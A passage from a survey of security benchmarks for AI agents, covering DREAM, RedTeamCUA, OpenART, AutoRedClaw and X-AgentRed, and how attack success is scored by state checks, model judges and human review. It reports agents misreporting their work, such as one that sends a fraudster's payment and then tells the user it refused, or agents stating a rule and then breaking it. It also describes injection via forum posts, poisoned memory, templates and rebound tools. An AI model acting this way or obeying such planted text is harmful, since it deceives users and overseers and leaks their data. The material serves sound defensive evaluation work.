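DREAM sends every step to the agent as a request from its user, which makes it a direct attack. Its results don't show that an outsider could do the same by sending an invoice. For the office assistant, the closest real-world attacker would be someone who had taken over the employee's account, or a colleague who could message the assistant, as in NVIDIA's tests.

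A language model also maintains the simulated state and decides whether each step succeeded. If the agent invents a patient number to be helpful, the model may add it to the knowledge graph as a fact and count a later step that uses it as a success. The planner runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models under test. Lu and colleagues tried other planners and found that longer chains scored higher with all of them, but the increase was much smaller with weaker ones. A published DREAM score therefore depends on the attacker as well as the target.

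When Lu and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash extra instructions to refuse harmful requests, a standard defence, the attack success rate rose from 76% to 83%. They think a long series of innocent-looking requests weakens the effect of instructions given at the start. The attacker's role may also help explain the result. Each request comes from someone the model is supposed to obey and looks harmless by itself, so the extra instructions give the model little reason to refuse.

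### From a web page to the user's computer

*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) studies a shorter route, where the attacker is a real outsider. The agents operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. The test environment connects a virtual Ubuntu computer to replicas of a file-sharing service, a forum like Reddit and a chat service like Slack. The user asks the agent to find technical instructions on one of these sites and carry them out, for example to install a program. The attacker can write only where an ordinary visitor could, such as in a forum comment, and claims that a harmful step is a necessary part of the job.

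The danger comes from giving the agent access to both the forum and the user's computer. A false instruction on the forum does no harm if the agent only reads it, and the computer contains no text from the attacker. Some attacks end on the computer, for instance by deleting a file. Others try to make the agent return to the web and post a private file from the computer or send it to the attacker.

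Liao and colleagues combined nine user tasks with 24 attacker goals and wrote each of the 216 pairs in four versions, with a vague or detailed user request and an attack in words or code. All 864 cases were fixed in advance. Unlike DREAM's planner, this attacker doesn't learn, and it doesn't have to discover anything because the planted text already names the file to delete or steal. They defend naming the file by arguing that some file names are common and that a state check needs a definite target.

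An agent that never finds the forum post can't obey it, so the team separated getting lost from resisting. In the main test, prepared actions take the agent directly to the page with the attack. State checks give the ASR, and a model judge estimates how often the agent at least tried to do what the attacker wanted. An attack counts as successful if it works in any of three runs:

| Agent | Attempted the attacker's goal | Attack succeeded |
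|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 66.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 64.4% | 42.9% |
| OpenAI's Operator, with a user who approves everything | 47.8% | 30.9% |
| OpenAI's Operator, with a user who stops attacks when asked | 14.1% | 7.6% |

Attacks that had to return to the web succeeded much less often than those that ended on the computer. On the file-sharing site and the forum, no agent completed the theft of a file, though GPT-4o tried in 73% and 88% of cases respectively. On the chat service, where sending something is easier and looks more natural, thefts succeeded in 3% to 33% of cases, depending on the agent. Each additional stage gives an attack another chance to fail, which DREAM's severity scores tend to hide because they give credit for the part that worked. The agents also had only ten steps per run, which may explain some of the zero success rates, and Liao and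 colleagues expect more capable agents to complete such thefts.

### Getting lost or holding out

The team then took 50 cases with especially high attack success and let the agents start from the beginning, with up to 50 steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ASR fell from 100% on these cases to 50%, and that of Operator with the approving user fell from 94% to 42%. Liao and colleagues read through the trajectories to find out why attacks failed, and later added newer models:

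| Agent | Never reached the attack | Ignored or detected it | Tried but couldn't finish | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, approving user | 11 | 16 | 2 | 21 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 15 | 3 | 7 | 25 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 38 of 46 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 of 50 |

Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.6 both have an ASR of 50%, but for very different reasons. Sonnet 3.7 often got lost or failed to finish, while Opus 4.6 always reached the planted text and recognised it as an attack half the time. Among the runs that reached the text, attacks succeeded in 25 of 35 (71%) against Sonnet 3.7 and 25 of 50 (50%) against Opus 4.6. Better navigation alone would therefore probably make Sonnet 3.7 more dangerous. Opus 4.5, with an ASR of 83%, is a rough example. A company that saw only the two 50% figures could miss this risk and expect a more skilful successor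 to either model to be equally safe.

These 50 cases were the hardest in the benchmark, so 83% and 50% aren't estimates for all 864 cases. Opus 4.6 also doesn't fit the early pattern in AgentDojo, where more capable models were easier to attack. It is more capable than Opus 4.5 but had a lower ASR, because it detected 25 attacks and Opus 4.5 detected only three.

### Testing the connections between applications

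Defences that check one application at a time did badly in RedTeamCUA. Liao and colleagues tried two tools for detecting planted instructions that had performed well on AgentDojo. One flagged none of the 50 high-risk pages, and the best version of the other flagged 30%. The planted text looks like ordinary installation advice, and the harm comes from the command the agent will run on another system. Telling the agents to watch for planted instructions and keep to the user's request cut the ASR by nearly half, to around 50%. That advice is more useful here than in DREAM because the agent can compare the attacker's text with what the user asked for.

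Asking only for the instructions and saying there was no need to carry them out worked better for most agents. With this request, the attack success rate against the computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell to zero, from 47% with a vague request to do the job and 39% with a detailed one. The rate against GPT-4o was still 37%, so asking an agent not to act doesn't reliably stop attacks when it can still act.

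RedTeamCUA has no attacks that stay on the web or start on the computer, so it can't show how much of the danger comes from combining the two. A tester of the office assistant could measure this for the fraudster's invitation by running three versions of the attack: one with the bank details in a calendar note, one with them in an ordinary email, and one with them in a calendar entry that clearly names the outsider who sent it. If the fraudster succeeded often in the first version and rarely in the others, the assistant's trust in the calendar would be the likely cause. The tester should report how many complete attacks ended in a payment and how far the others got.

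If the payment account can pay only suppliers on an approved list, and the assistant cannot edit the list or the bank details on it, the fraudster's attack stops at the payment step even if the assistant treats the note as genuine.

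## Changing the environment around a fixed task

A tester can move the fraudster's bank details from a calendar note to an email between runs and keep everything else the same, including the employee's request and the definition of theft. A consistent difference in the results must then come from where the details appeared. OpenART applies this idea to a whole test by letting the attacker change only the environment between rounds.

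If an attacker can choose the agent's task, it can raise its success rate by picking a task that is easier to exploit. VPI-Bench's results suggest it would pick a request to reply to emails over a request to summarise them. When the task and the harm are fixed, two attackers with the same budget and access differ only in what they write and where they put it.

The restriction is less helpful for comparing agents. Every agent starts from the same scenario, but the attacker responds to each agent's behaviour, so by the third round two agents may be reading quite different files.

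### Generating the scenarios

A language model writes OpenART's scenarios. It starts with a short description of a work situation, such as a project lead who combines support tickets, emails and calendar records into a weekly report. It then writes the request, the files and a program that checks whether private material has reached a public output. OpenART also collected 589,742 tools, MCP servers and skills from public sources, and its software discards any that don't load.

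Before accepting a scenario, the software tests its checking program on finished and unfinished work, each with and without a leak. If something fails, the model uses the error messages to repair the scenario. The team accepted 10,513 scenarios in 50 domains, from banking to gaming, or about 210 per domain. Each request must sound harmless and not name the private files or tell the agent to avoid anything, so the agent has to work out from the files what it may publish.

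The shortest successful path through an OpenART scenario takes a median of 97 tool calls, compared with 15 in DTap and two in AgentDojo. The median dependency depth, the longest chain of calls in which each needs the one before, is 32. These long tasks are OpenART's main addition to earlier tests. However, the instructions to the generating model give 60 to 100 calls as an example range and 90 as a target, so the median doesn't show how long real office tasks are.

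The services are also simpler than DTap's replicas. Many appear as folders in the agent's workspace, containing a snapshot of a code repository or a queue of files waiting for upload. *ToolHazard* (2026) also generates its test environments automatically, but it builds an executable program for each one and then checks its quality.

OpenART can run one scenario on 15 agent products because it has an adapter for each that translates the attacker's changes into that product's own files. For example, standing instructions go in CLAUDE.md for one agent and AGENTS.md for another. The attacker can change up to eight surfaces: workspace files, standing instructions, skills, tools, MCP servers, short-term memory, the current plan and long-term memory. Only workspace files, standing instructions, tools and MCP servers are open to attack in all 15 products, and the plan is open in only two, Codex and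 Kilo.

### Searching for a combination of changes

Some changes work only in combination. Suppose the office assistant writes a weekly payment report that suppliers can read, and the attacker wants staff bank details to appear in it. A new column in the report template might look odd unless a policy note explains it. OpenART represents such dependencies as a hypergraph, a network in which one link can join several points. A language model proposes possible changes and the links between them, the software picks a path through them, and the model writes the files. The agent then does the same job in the altered workspace.

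After the run, the search has to decide which changes deserve credit. It favours the steps that raised the best score so far. A simplified rule with invented numbers shows the principle. Suppose the policy note is already in place and the best score is 0.3. The search can next alter the template, the assistant's memory or a calendar entry, whose current values are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. If it chooses in proportion to these values, it picks the template with a probability of 0.2/0.5, or 40%. The new template raises the score to 0.7, so it earns a credit of 0.4, and its value *V* moves part of the way towards that credit:

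new *V* = *V* + α(credit − *V*)

With α = 0.5, the template's value rises from 0.2 to 0.3, and the search would now choose it from the same position half the time (0.3/0.6). The policy note gets no credit for this rise because it was already there. If the search gave credit only at the end of a path, the result wouldn't show which of the two changes had helped.

The search also keeps an archive so that it doesn't settle on one trick. The archive has a cell *c* for each kind of attack and stores only the best attack in each cell. When a new attack η of that kind arrives, the update is

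*A*ₜ₊₁[*c*] = whichever of *A*ₜ[*c*] and η has the higher *F*

where *A*ₜ[*c*] is the attack stored in the cell at round *t* and *F* is the archive's score. If template attacks and memory attacks had separate cells with best scores of 0.7 and 0.4, the archive would reject a new template attack that scored 0.6 but store a memory attack that scored 0.5. The search makes its next candidates by editing good attacks slightly and by reusing parts of archived ones. The attacking model itself needs no further training.

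### How often the attacks succeeded

The pooled ASR over all 75 combinations of agent and model was 85.0%, with differences between models accounting for more of the variation than differences between agents. A success requires both a program and a model judge to confirm the leak. These are the averages over the 15 agents:

| Model | Benign task success | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.2% | 59.2% |
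| GLM-5.2 | 85.0% | 87.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.0% | 88.5% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 80.8% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 82.9% | 94.7% |

Claude Opus 4.8 completed more of the ordinary work than any other model tested and leaked the least, so its lower attack success rate doesn't come from failing to complete tasks. It still leaked private material in well over half the scenarios.

OpenART counts the best result from several rounds, so the attack success rate (ASR) in a single round could be much lower. For example, an attacker who succeeded in 32% of rounds would succeed at least once in five independent rounds about 85% of the time.

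The published table also doesn't show how often the agents leaked private material before the attacker changed anything. Nobody has told the agent which files are private, so a careless agent might publish some of them even without an attack. A tester who uses this method should run every scenario once without changes and report those leaks separately.

### What the extra surfaces add

The OpenART team restricted parts of the attack to see what each part contributed. All versions had the same budget and attacked agents that ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro:

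| Version of the attack | ASR |
|---|---|
| Full method | 94.7% |
| Workspace files only | 92.5% |
| All surfaces, with credit only at the end of a path | 92.1% |
| All surfaces, without the archive | 90.8% |
| Standing instructions only | 81.6% |
| MCP servers only | 73.1% |
| Tools only | 71.4% |

The team concludes that coordinated changes across surfaces work better than changes to any one surface, but the advantage over the best single surface is only 2.2 percentage points. An attacker limited to workspace files but using the full search did slightly better than one with access to every surface and a weaker search. For this model, how the attacker learned from earlier rounds seems to have mattered about as much as access to the other seven surfaces.

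DeepSeek-V4-Pro may not be the best model for this comparison, because an ASR of 92.5% leaves little room for improvement. Coordination could add more against Claude Opus 4.8, which resisted more of the attacks. OpenART also defines "workspace" broadly, to include source records, upload queues and the folders that stand in for outside services. An attacker limited to the workspace can therefore already coordinate changes across what would count as several applications in other tests.

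OpenART's "instruction-only" attack works only through persistent guidance files, which the paper calls instructions, and leaves the user's request unchanged. The 13.1-point gap between this attack and the full method is therefore between two ways of changing the environment. It doesn't show that changing the environment works better than rewriting the user's prompt.

The full method's advantage over instruction changes grew with scenario complexity. Using GPT-5.5, the team divided the scenarios into five equal groups. When it sorted them by dependency depth or number of tool calls, the advantage grew from about 2 points in the simplest group to about 17 in the most complex. The advantage grew less steadily when the team sorted by the number of file formats or by how many calls could run in parallel.

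This supports the team's warning that short tests can miss some weaknesses. The result for dependency depth is more informative than the one for tool calls, because the middle half of the scenarios have between 90 and 100 calls but depths from about 16 to 85. Neither comparison shows that complexity caused the difference, because a complex scenario also has more files for the attacker to alter and more occasions for the agent to read them. To separate these explanations, a tester could add harmless steps to a scenario without changing the number of files the attacker can alter.

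### The delay between reading and harm

For each of 10,000 trajectories, OpenART counted the actions between the agent first reading something the attacker had changed and first producing an unsafe output. The median gap was 37 actions, and half the trajectories fell between 20 and 66. Agents typically first read the altered material 23% of the way through the run and produced the first unsafe output 64% of the way through.

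The team calls this long-horizon safety drift and describes the altered state's influence as latent until the leak. The delay may simply come from the order of the work. OpenART's workflows run from finding sources through filtering, cross-checking and writing to publication, and it counts only private material in a public output as harm. An agent that decided to include the bank details as soon as it read the false policy would still have to finish the report before leaking them. To test for drift, the tester would need to count the actions between the agent reading an ordinary source file and publishing material from it. If that number were also about 37, the delay would not be evidence of drift.

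The measurement is useful even if nothing drifts, because a test that stops after ten steps would record most of these attacks as failures. A monitor or human reviewer who checks only the few actions after a suspicious file appears would miss them too.

### Five patterns of failure

Based on the trajectories, OpenART describes five recurring ways a changed environment led agents to leak. It doesn't report how often each occurs.

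In safety-debt accumulation, the agent postpones a decision about risk and later treats it as settled. In one case, GPT-5.5 had to prepare a weekly handover from payment and communication records, and the attacker added a finance form whose required fields included national identity numbers and confidential prices. The agent recognised that its sources were sensitive and said it would leave out login secrets, but it filled in every required field. From then on it checked whether the form was complete, and nobody questioned whether the form should exist. The model judge found credential data in the finished package.

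In plan–referent drift, the plan stays the same while something it refers to changes. In one example, Claude Opus 4.8 followed the same reporting workflow in two rounds. In the second, the template at the usual location had changed, and a new file linked the template's sections to personnel reviews and confidential meetings. The agent said it had masked the sensitive values, but some were still in the published draft.

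An agent can also reject risky content in one place and later accept the same kind of content from a source it trusts more. In another run, Claude Opus 4.8 excluded suspicious text it found in ordinary records but copied similar text from the footer of an official template, then published the report in three places.

Other changes are harmless individually but dangerous together, which the team calls coalition-only activation. In its example, GPT-5.5 at first summarised sensitive records without reproducing the protected passages. After the attacker added a note about documenting sources and changed the template, the agent reproduced material from seven of eight protected categories. The example compares only the original environment with one that contains both changes, so it doesn't show whether either change would have worked alone.

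In capability rebinding, a tool keeps its name but does something different. A tool called "publish report" might save to an internal archive in one round and post to an outside site in the next. Unlike the other cases, this is an example the team constructed and left out of its results. Indirect evidence for it comes from attacks that changed only tools or only MCP servers, which succeeded more than 70% of the time.

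In several of these cases, it is debatable whether the agent is to blame. It cannot see the rule defining harm, and official-looking forms and templates contain instructions to include the private data. A new employee might follow them too. The results still matter to a company because the leak is real either way, but the remedy may be to control who can edit the template rather than to replace the model.

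### Who could make these changes?

OpenART's attacker writes directly to guidance files, memory and official templates. A fraudster who can only send emails would first have to get the malicious content into those places. OpenART mostly measures what happens once the content is there.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRedClaw*, tested injection and triggering separately on OpenClaw and similar assistants that keep memory and instructions between sessions. The "inject" tests start with clean files and check whether outside material, such as an email or web page, can cause the assistant to write malicious content into them. The "trigger" tests start with that content already in the files and check whether it causes harm during a later task. After the test-generating system had produced 1,500 samples, 20.1% of the inject samples and 46.1% of the trigger samples had worked against OpenClaw.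 Some attacks may have failed because the samples were badly constructed, so these rates don't reflect only the assistant's robustness.

An outsider's attack works only if both stages succeed. If the rates applied to a single attack and the stages were independent, the whole attack would work about 9% of the time (0.201 × 0.461). Li and colleagues didn't run the stages one after the other, so the true figure could be higher or lower. A tester who starts with memory already poisoned and reports 46% as the risk from a stranger's email would probably overstate that risk.

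The weak points also differ between the two stages. In a benchmark built from the successful samples, the assistant's personality file was the easiest to poison, with an average ASR of 42.7% across products. The general instruction file caused the most damage once altered (50.9%). Skills were the hardest to poison in almost every product, because the assistant has to find a malicious package, possibly download it, and install it. DTap's 83.3% ASR for attacks through skills on two of its agents does not reflect this difficulty, since those attackers could alter the skills directly.

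OpenART's attacker also learns between rounds which of its altered files the agent never opened and whether the planted text looked natural. The attacker in *ConArtist* (2026) uses much less information. It collects deception strategies in an earlier exploration phase, then chooses among them with a set of rules that don't use the target's internal trajectory or refusals. A tester could do something similar with OpenART by training the search on practice scenarios, then attacking new ones without feedback. The drop in attack success rate would show how much the feedback had contributed.

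### Changing the request and the harm as well

Real assistants gain new services over time, and each one can combine with the others in ways that an existing task list doesn't cover. *X-AgentRed* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searches for such combinations by giving every scenario its own request, starting state and harm. The scenarios don't need an outside attacker. In one, a user asks the agent to post a closure summary of a billing dispute in a Slack channel that is shared with an outside debt collector. The agent gathers the customer's address, payments and internal ticket notes, and posts them there.

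The method starts with a graph of 914 tools from 30 simulated services. For each tool, a language model lists what the tool needs before it can run, what it produces and what harm it could do. The software then draws an arrow from one tool to another if the first can supply something the second needs, which gives 29,367 arrows in total. For the office assistant, an arrow would lead from searching the contacts to sending an email, because an email needs an address.

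To build a scenario, the software picks a tool that could cause a given harm and follows the graph's arrows backwards from it at random. A path ending in a sent email might begin with a document search and a contact lookup. The model then writes an innocent request and a starting state in which following this path could do harm. If the path does cause harm, the software swaps some of the less important tools for neighbouring ones in the graph and tries again. If the agent gets stuck, the software identifies what was missing and rebuilds the earlier steps. In one case, a blocked database query needed authentication, and the repaired workflow posted a company's treasury holdings to a channel with 214 members.

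Jung and colleagues, who worked at Meta, ran 250 scenarios against each of four models. They compared the results with those of STAC, an earlier method that combines harmless tool calls into harmful chains. STAC used the same 250 scenarios for every model. The rates are the shares of scenarios that ended in harm:

| Target model | STAC | X-AgentRed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.0% | 7.6% |
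| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.6% | 18.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 12.4% | 31.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14.0% | 19.6% |

GPT-5.6 Sol has the highest rate with STAC, and GLM-5.2 has the highest with X-AgentRed. Either could be the riskier model, because X-AgentRed adapts its scenarios to each target and may have given GLM-5.2 scenarios that suited its weaknesses. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also had at most 256 tools at a time, while the others had all 914. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the scenarios and simulated the services, and was also one of the targets.

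X-AgentRed's runs used 41.5% of the available tools on average, compared with 13.9% for STAC's. This breadth comes mostly from the graph, because learning from earlier attempts added little to the number of harmful scenarios. Paths chosen at random led to harm in 18.0% of scenarios, compared with 27.7% for variations on successful paths and 15.5% for repaired paths. At the random rate, 1,000 scenarios would have produced 180 harmful outcomes, and the actual total was 192. Learning's true contribution may be somewhat larger, because some of the random paths came from a graph that earlier feedback had improved. The rates of harm did not rise steadily over the five rounds, averaging 16.5%, 24%, 16%, 19% and 20.5% across the four models.

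The user's side of the conversation also changes during a run. After the opening request, the software writes follow-up messages based on the agent's replies until harm occurs or the run reaches its limit. The judges found evidence of harm in the opening turn in 1.1% of scenarios, compared with 19.2% over the full trajectories. Jung and colleagues caution that this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the follow-up messages, because the judges assessed complete trajectories rather than the opening turn separately. Still, it means the results can't be attributed to the starting environment alone, as they could if the user had sent only one message.

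The rates also depend heavily on who judges the outcome. Both model judges had to agree that harm had occurred. If one had been enough, GLM-5.2's rate would have been 60.8% instead of 31.6%.

The paper's title refers to evolving ecosystems, but all the experiments used the same 30 services, with one run per configuration. To test directly what happens when an assistant gains a service, researchers could run the search on 29 of them, add the last one and count the harmful paths that depend on it.

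A company could use both approaches in turn. A graph of its own tools would help it find risky combinations its staff hadn't thought of. For each scenario it found, it could then keep the request and the definition of harm fixed and change only the environment when comparing assistants.

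## Deciding whether an attack succeeded

In X-AgentRed, GLM-5.2's measured harm rate fell by nearly half when both model judges, rather than just one, had to find harm, although the agent's actions were the same. State checks, model judges and human reviewers can also disagree about the same run.

### One run, three verdicts

Suppose the office assistant reads the fraudster's email, which gives new bank details for a supplier. The model then issues two tool calls together. One pays $2,500 to the new account, and the other checks whether the account is on the list of approved suppliers. The harness runs both before the model reads either result. The payment goes through, and the check shows that the account is not on the list. The assistant then writes to the employee, "I can't pay this invoice because the bank details look fraudulent," even though it has already sent the money.

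| Scoring method | Evidence used | Verdict | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| State check | The payment record, which shows $2,500 in the fraudster's simulated account | Attack succeeded | A programmer's time once, then almost nothing per run |
| Model judge given the final message | The refusal | Attack failed | One short model call per run |
| Human reviewer given the trajectory | The payment, followed by the refusal | Attack succeeded, and the refusal came too late | Several minutes per run |

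A model judge that read the whole trajectory would probably notice the payment too, but it would cost more per run.

In DTap, agents often acted before refusing on OpenAI's Agents SDK and Google's ADK. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because these harnesses encourage models to issue tool calls in batches, while Claude Code and OpenClaw make them one at a time. Running the same model and attacks on one harness, with batching on and then off, would test this conjecture.

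*REDAgentBench* (2026) measured how much harm testers miss when they rely on the transcript. According to a summary on Daniel Vaughan's blog, it ran 1,661 cases in sandboxed workspace, email, browser, banking and file services. Judging from the transcript gave harm rates 7.73 to 11.72 percentage points lower than checking the environment. If that gap applies to the average attack success rate of 65.69%, judging from the transcript would have missed at least 12% to 18% of harmful runs.

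Agents also stated the applicable rule correctly and then broke it in 17.92% of the confirmed harmful executions examined for this behavior. The figure was 5.48% under the strictest definition, which required the agent to acknowledge that the action was still prohibited. A judge that gives credit for such statements would score some of these runs as safe.

### What a state check can miss

For an unauthorised payment, DTap's state check looks for the transaction in the simulated PayPal account. An attack counts as successful only if it fully achieves its goal. The DTap paper argues that judging from trajectories or with language models is easier to game. It cites AgentDojo as an example of this weakness, which is odd because AgentDojo uses state checks for a similar reason.

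A check of the final state can miss harm that leaves no trace there. If the assistant pays the fraudster and then reverses the payment, the balance looks normal, although a real fraudster might already have withdrawn the money. Opening a salary file may not change any data. The tester should check the transaction log and the record of tool calls as well as the final state.

*SINGED* (2026) shows that checking only an agent's output can miss forbidden actions. Its agents could use a counterfeit resource that did the job properly but also did something forbidden, such as sending an extra network request. In one experiment, all 180 outputs were correct, but the forbidden action occurred in 27 runs (15%). In a larger experiment with 20 model releases, agents used the counterfeit in 167 of 1,500 runs and completed the user's task in all 167.

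State checks also depend on tools making the changes they report. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) found that a tool in MedAgentBench, a benchmark that uses clinical records, returns a message to the agent that its change was "accepted and executed successfully" when no code makes the change. The grader uses this message as its evidence. The maintainers had documented the problem, but not in anything the agent reads. If the office's payment tool worked this way, a grader that relied on the tool's messages would record thefts when no money had moved, while a check of the account would record none.

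### What a model judge adds

A model judge helps when success depends on meaning. A program can find a bank account number in an email, but it can't easily decide whether a vague summary revealed that a colleague was ill. *OpenAgentSafety* combines rule-based checks with model judges to catch both overt and subtle unsafe behaviour.

A judge may flag many harmful runs without being able to tell them from harmless ones. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tested for this by inserting faults into clean runs and comparing each faulty run with its original. It calculated

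Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of matching clean runs flagged

For four of six types of fault, the agent's final reply was identical in the faulty and clean versions. A 14-billion-parameter judge that was given only the user's request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these faulty runs. It flagged the clean versions just as often, so its Δ was zero. A tester who looked only at the faulty runs would have thought the judge was detecting the faults.

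Changing the judge can also change the score. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) asked models to find the mistake in 47 failed runs, with ten successful ones mixed in. The GPT-6 judges answered "no mistake" for only one of the failures but reported a mistake in eight of the ten successes. GPT-5.5 answered "no mistake" for 11 of the failures. These were not attack tests, and a successful run can contain a mistake that the agent later corrected. Still, a company that upgraded its judge between two security tests could see the ASR rise without any change in the assistant.

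Judges can also mistake the presence of an attack for its success. *AgentDrift* (2026) tested a simple classifier that looked for features such as suspicious keywords and outside addresses. It flagged 18.7% of runs in which the agent had resisted an attack, compared with 10.5% of benign runs, because the malicious text was still in the trajectory. Testers can check a judge for this error by giving it pairs of runs in which an office assistant receives the same fraudulent email but pays in only one of them.

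### Human review and audits of benchmarks

A human reviewer can notice harm that nobody thought to write a check for, such as a genuine invoice paid twice, but reading every run takes too long. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (Bousetouane, 2026) reports an experiment with 470 runs of 50 turns each. At an assumed 30 seconds per turn, one person would need about 196 hours to read them all once. Bousetouane proposes that experts write the scenarios and scoring rules in advance and that software apply them. He is affiliated with ProofAgent.ai, whose software does this. Regardless of his affiliation, his distinction between facts that can be established from the record and scores that depend on judgement is useful. A program can establish whether the assistant called the payment tool, but a person may have to decide whether its message misled the employee.

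Expert review can also reveal that errors are more common in one kind of label than another. For *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of data analysis, experts who couldn't see the benchmark's labels agreed with 39 of the 40 labels against proceeding and 16 of the 20 in favor, though the team did not change any of the five disputed labels. A security tester should therefore review samples of both successful and failed attacks.

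*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures and sorted them into genuine agent failures, scoring errors, broken tasks and cases with too little evidence. Because it covers only runs scored as failures, it can show how often a benchmark wrongly fails an agent but not how often it wrongly passes one. A similar audit of attacks scored as failures would find successful attacks that the scoring missed, but it would not find failed attacks scored as successes.

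*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) turns such problems into a checklist. One part covers task validity, meaning that an agent succeeds at the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Another covers outcome validity, meaning that the score is positive if and only if the agent succeeded. *EnvOS* (2026) cites the checklist's finding that flaws in existing benchmarks can change measured performance by up to 100% in relative terms, which could turn a true rate of 20% into 40%. *EnvOS* also cites the Open Computer study, in which hard-coded checks agreed with human reviewers better than a model judge did.

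### Requiring two judges to agree

OpenART counts a leak only if a program and a model judge, GLM-5.2, both confirm it. In a human audit, 99.3% of the sampled programs were correct. The effect of requiring agreement is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs contain a real leak. The program catches 95% of the leaks and raises a false alarm in 5% of the clean runs. The model judge catches 90% and raises a false alarm in 10%. If their errors are independent, the expected results are:

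| Rule | Real leaks counted | False alarms counted | Reported ASR (true rate 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 95 | 45 | 14.0% |
| Model judge alone | 90 | 90 | 18.0% |
| Both must agree | 85.5 | 4.5 | 9.0% |
| Either is enough | 99.5 | 130.5 | 23.0% |

Requiring both judges to agree removes nearly all the false alarms but misses more real leaks. Requiring agreement helps less if the judges make the same mistakes. For example, if both rely on a list of private files that omits the salary file, neither will count a leak from it. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) argues more generally that agreement about a distorted signal isn't evidence that the signal is valid.

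OpenART may have this problem because GLM-5.2, the judge, was also one of the five models under attack. If it doesn't recognise a passage as private, then as the agent it may publish the passage, and as the judge it may approve the publication. That would make GLM-5.2 look safer than it is. Having a different model judge a sample of GLM-5.2's runs would show whether this happened.

The 99.3% figure covers the programs, not the model judge. If it holds for all 10,513 scenarios, about 74 of them have a faulty program. That would hardly affect an ASR of 85%, but it could greatly distort the ASR of a robust agent. If attacks truly succeeded in 1% of scenarios and every faulty program raised a false alarm, about 41% of the successes the programs recorded would be false, and the model judge would have to catch them.

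### When the attacker learns the judge's mistakes

An adaptive attacker keeps the attacks that the judge counts as successes, including those it counts wrongly. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of failed attacks as successes, 100 independent failed attacks have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). An attacker that learns from the verdicts could find one sooner.

For example, a state check for the office might treat any outgoing email that contains a bank account number as a leak of staff details. The attacker could learn to make the assistant reply to the fraudster and quote the fraudster's own account number. The ASR would rise even though no private information had left the company. If the tester trained the attacker with reinforcement learning, the attacker might produce thousands of versions of this useless attack. If the check instead misses a real leak, the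 attacker gets no credit for it and will abandon a method that works.

A tester can limit both problems by reserving one scoring method for the final count, so the attacker gets no feedback from it. OpenART's model judge may serve this purpose, since the search uses the program's score and the paper mentions the judge only in the final count. DTap's attacker gets feedback from the same state check that determines success, but people reviewed the successful attacks before they went into the benchmark.

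*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) proposes re-checking recorded scores using the saved trajectory, the grading code and repeated runs. For the office assistant, the tester could replay each successful attack from a clean state and have a person confirm a sample of the thefts.

### Five outcomes behind one ASR

In RedTeamCUA, Liao and colleagues distinguished between attacks the agent never reached, attacks it ignored and attacks it couldn't finish. An attack can also partly succeed, for example if the agent puts staff bank details in a shared document but doesn't send them out. An attack success rate that counts only complete successes treats all these runs as equally safe.

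*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) uses a model judge to classify trajectories in a fixed series of steps. The judge first sets aside runs that stopped early, then checks whether the planted text appeared in the trajectory, and only then examines what the agent did and how it engaged with the text. It may label only observable behaviour and must not guess whether the agent noticed something without showing it. These labels help explain the attack success rate but don't affect it.

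Several tests record how far an attack got. *AgentHijack* (2026) separately checks whether the model wrote the attacker's text, produced the intended action and left the computer in the state the attacker wanted. *MobileProbe* (2026), which tests agents on phones, adds a model judge to its state checks in long tasks so that an agent that obeys an attack but can't finish it isn't mistaken for a robust one. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) measures how far the agent got through a reference sequence of malicious tool calls. This measure can overstate the harm, because an agent could complete three of four steps by reading emails and looking up a supplier, when only the fourth step, the payment, is harmful.

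On DTap's workflow tasks, GPT-OSS-120B on OpenAI's harness had the lowest success rate for indirect attacks among the eight agents (7.2%), but also the lowest success rate on benign tasks (56.8%). Chen and colleagues report that the agent complied with most attacks but often couldn't complete them.

An agent can ignore an attack without recognising it. In *SINGED*, seven model releases never used the counterfeit source when they had three sources to choose from, but used it in 55 of 175 runs when it was the only one.

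The tester also has to decide which runs to divide by. The following results are invented, with 100 attacked runs per agent:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Never saw the attack | 50 | 10 |
| Saw and ignored it | 15 | 50 |
| Tried but failed for lack of skill | 10 | 5 |
| Attack succeeded in part | 5 | 10 |
| Attack succeeded fully | 20 | 25 |
| **ASR among all runs** | **20%** | **25%** |
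| **ASR among runs that saw the attack** | **40% (20 of 50)** | **28% (25 of 90)** |
| **Acted on the attack after seeing it** | **70% (35 of 50)** | **44% (40 of 90)** |

Agent A looks safer than agent B if the tester counts every run, but less safe if the tester counts only runs in which the agent saw the attack. A company that wants to know how often a fraudster would get paid should count every run. To predict what would happen if A became better at finding emails, the company should look at the runs in which the agent saw the attack. That comparison can also mislead, because the 50 runs in which A found the email may have been the easier ones. Giving both agents the email directly avoids this problem.

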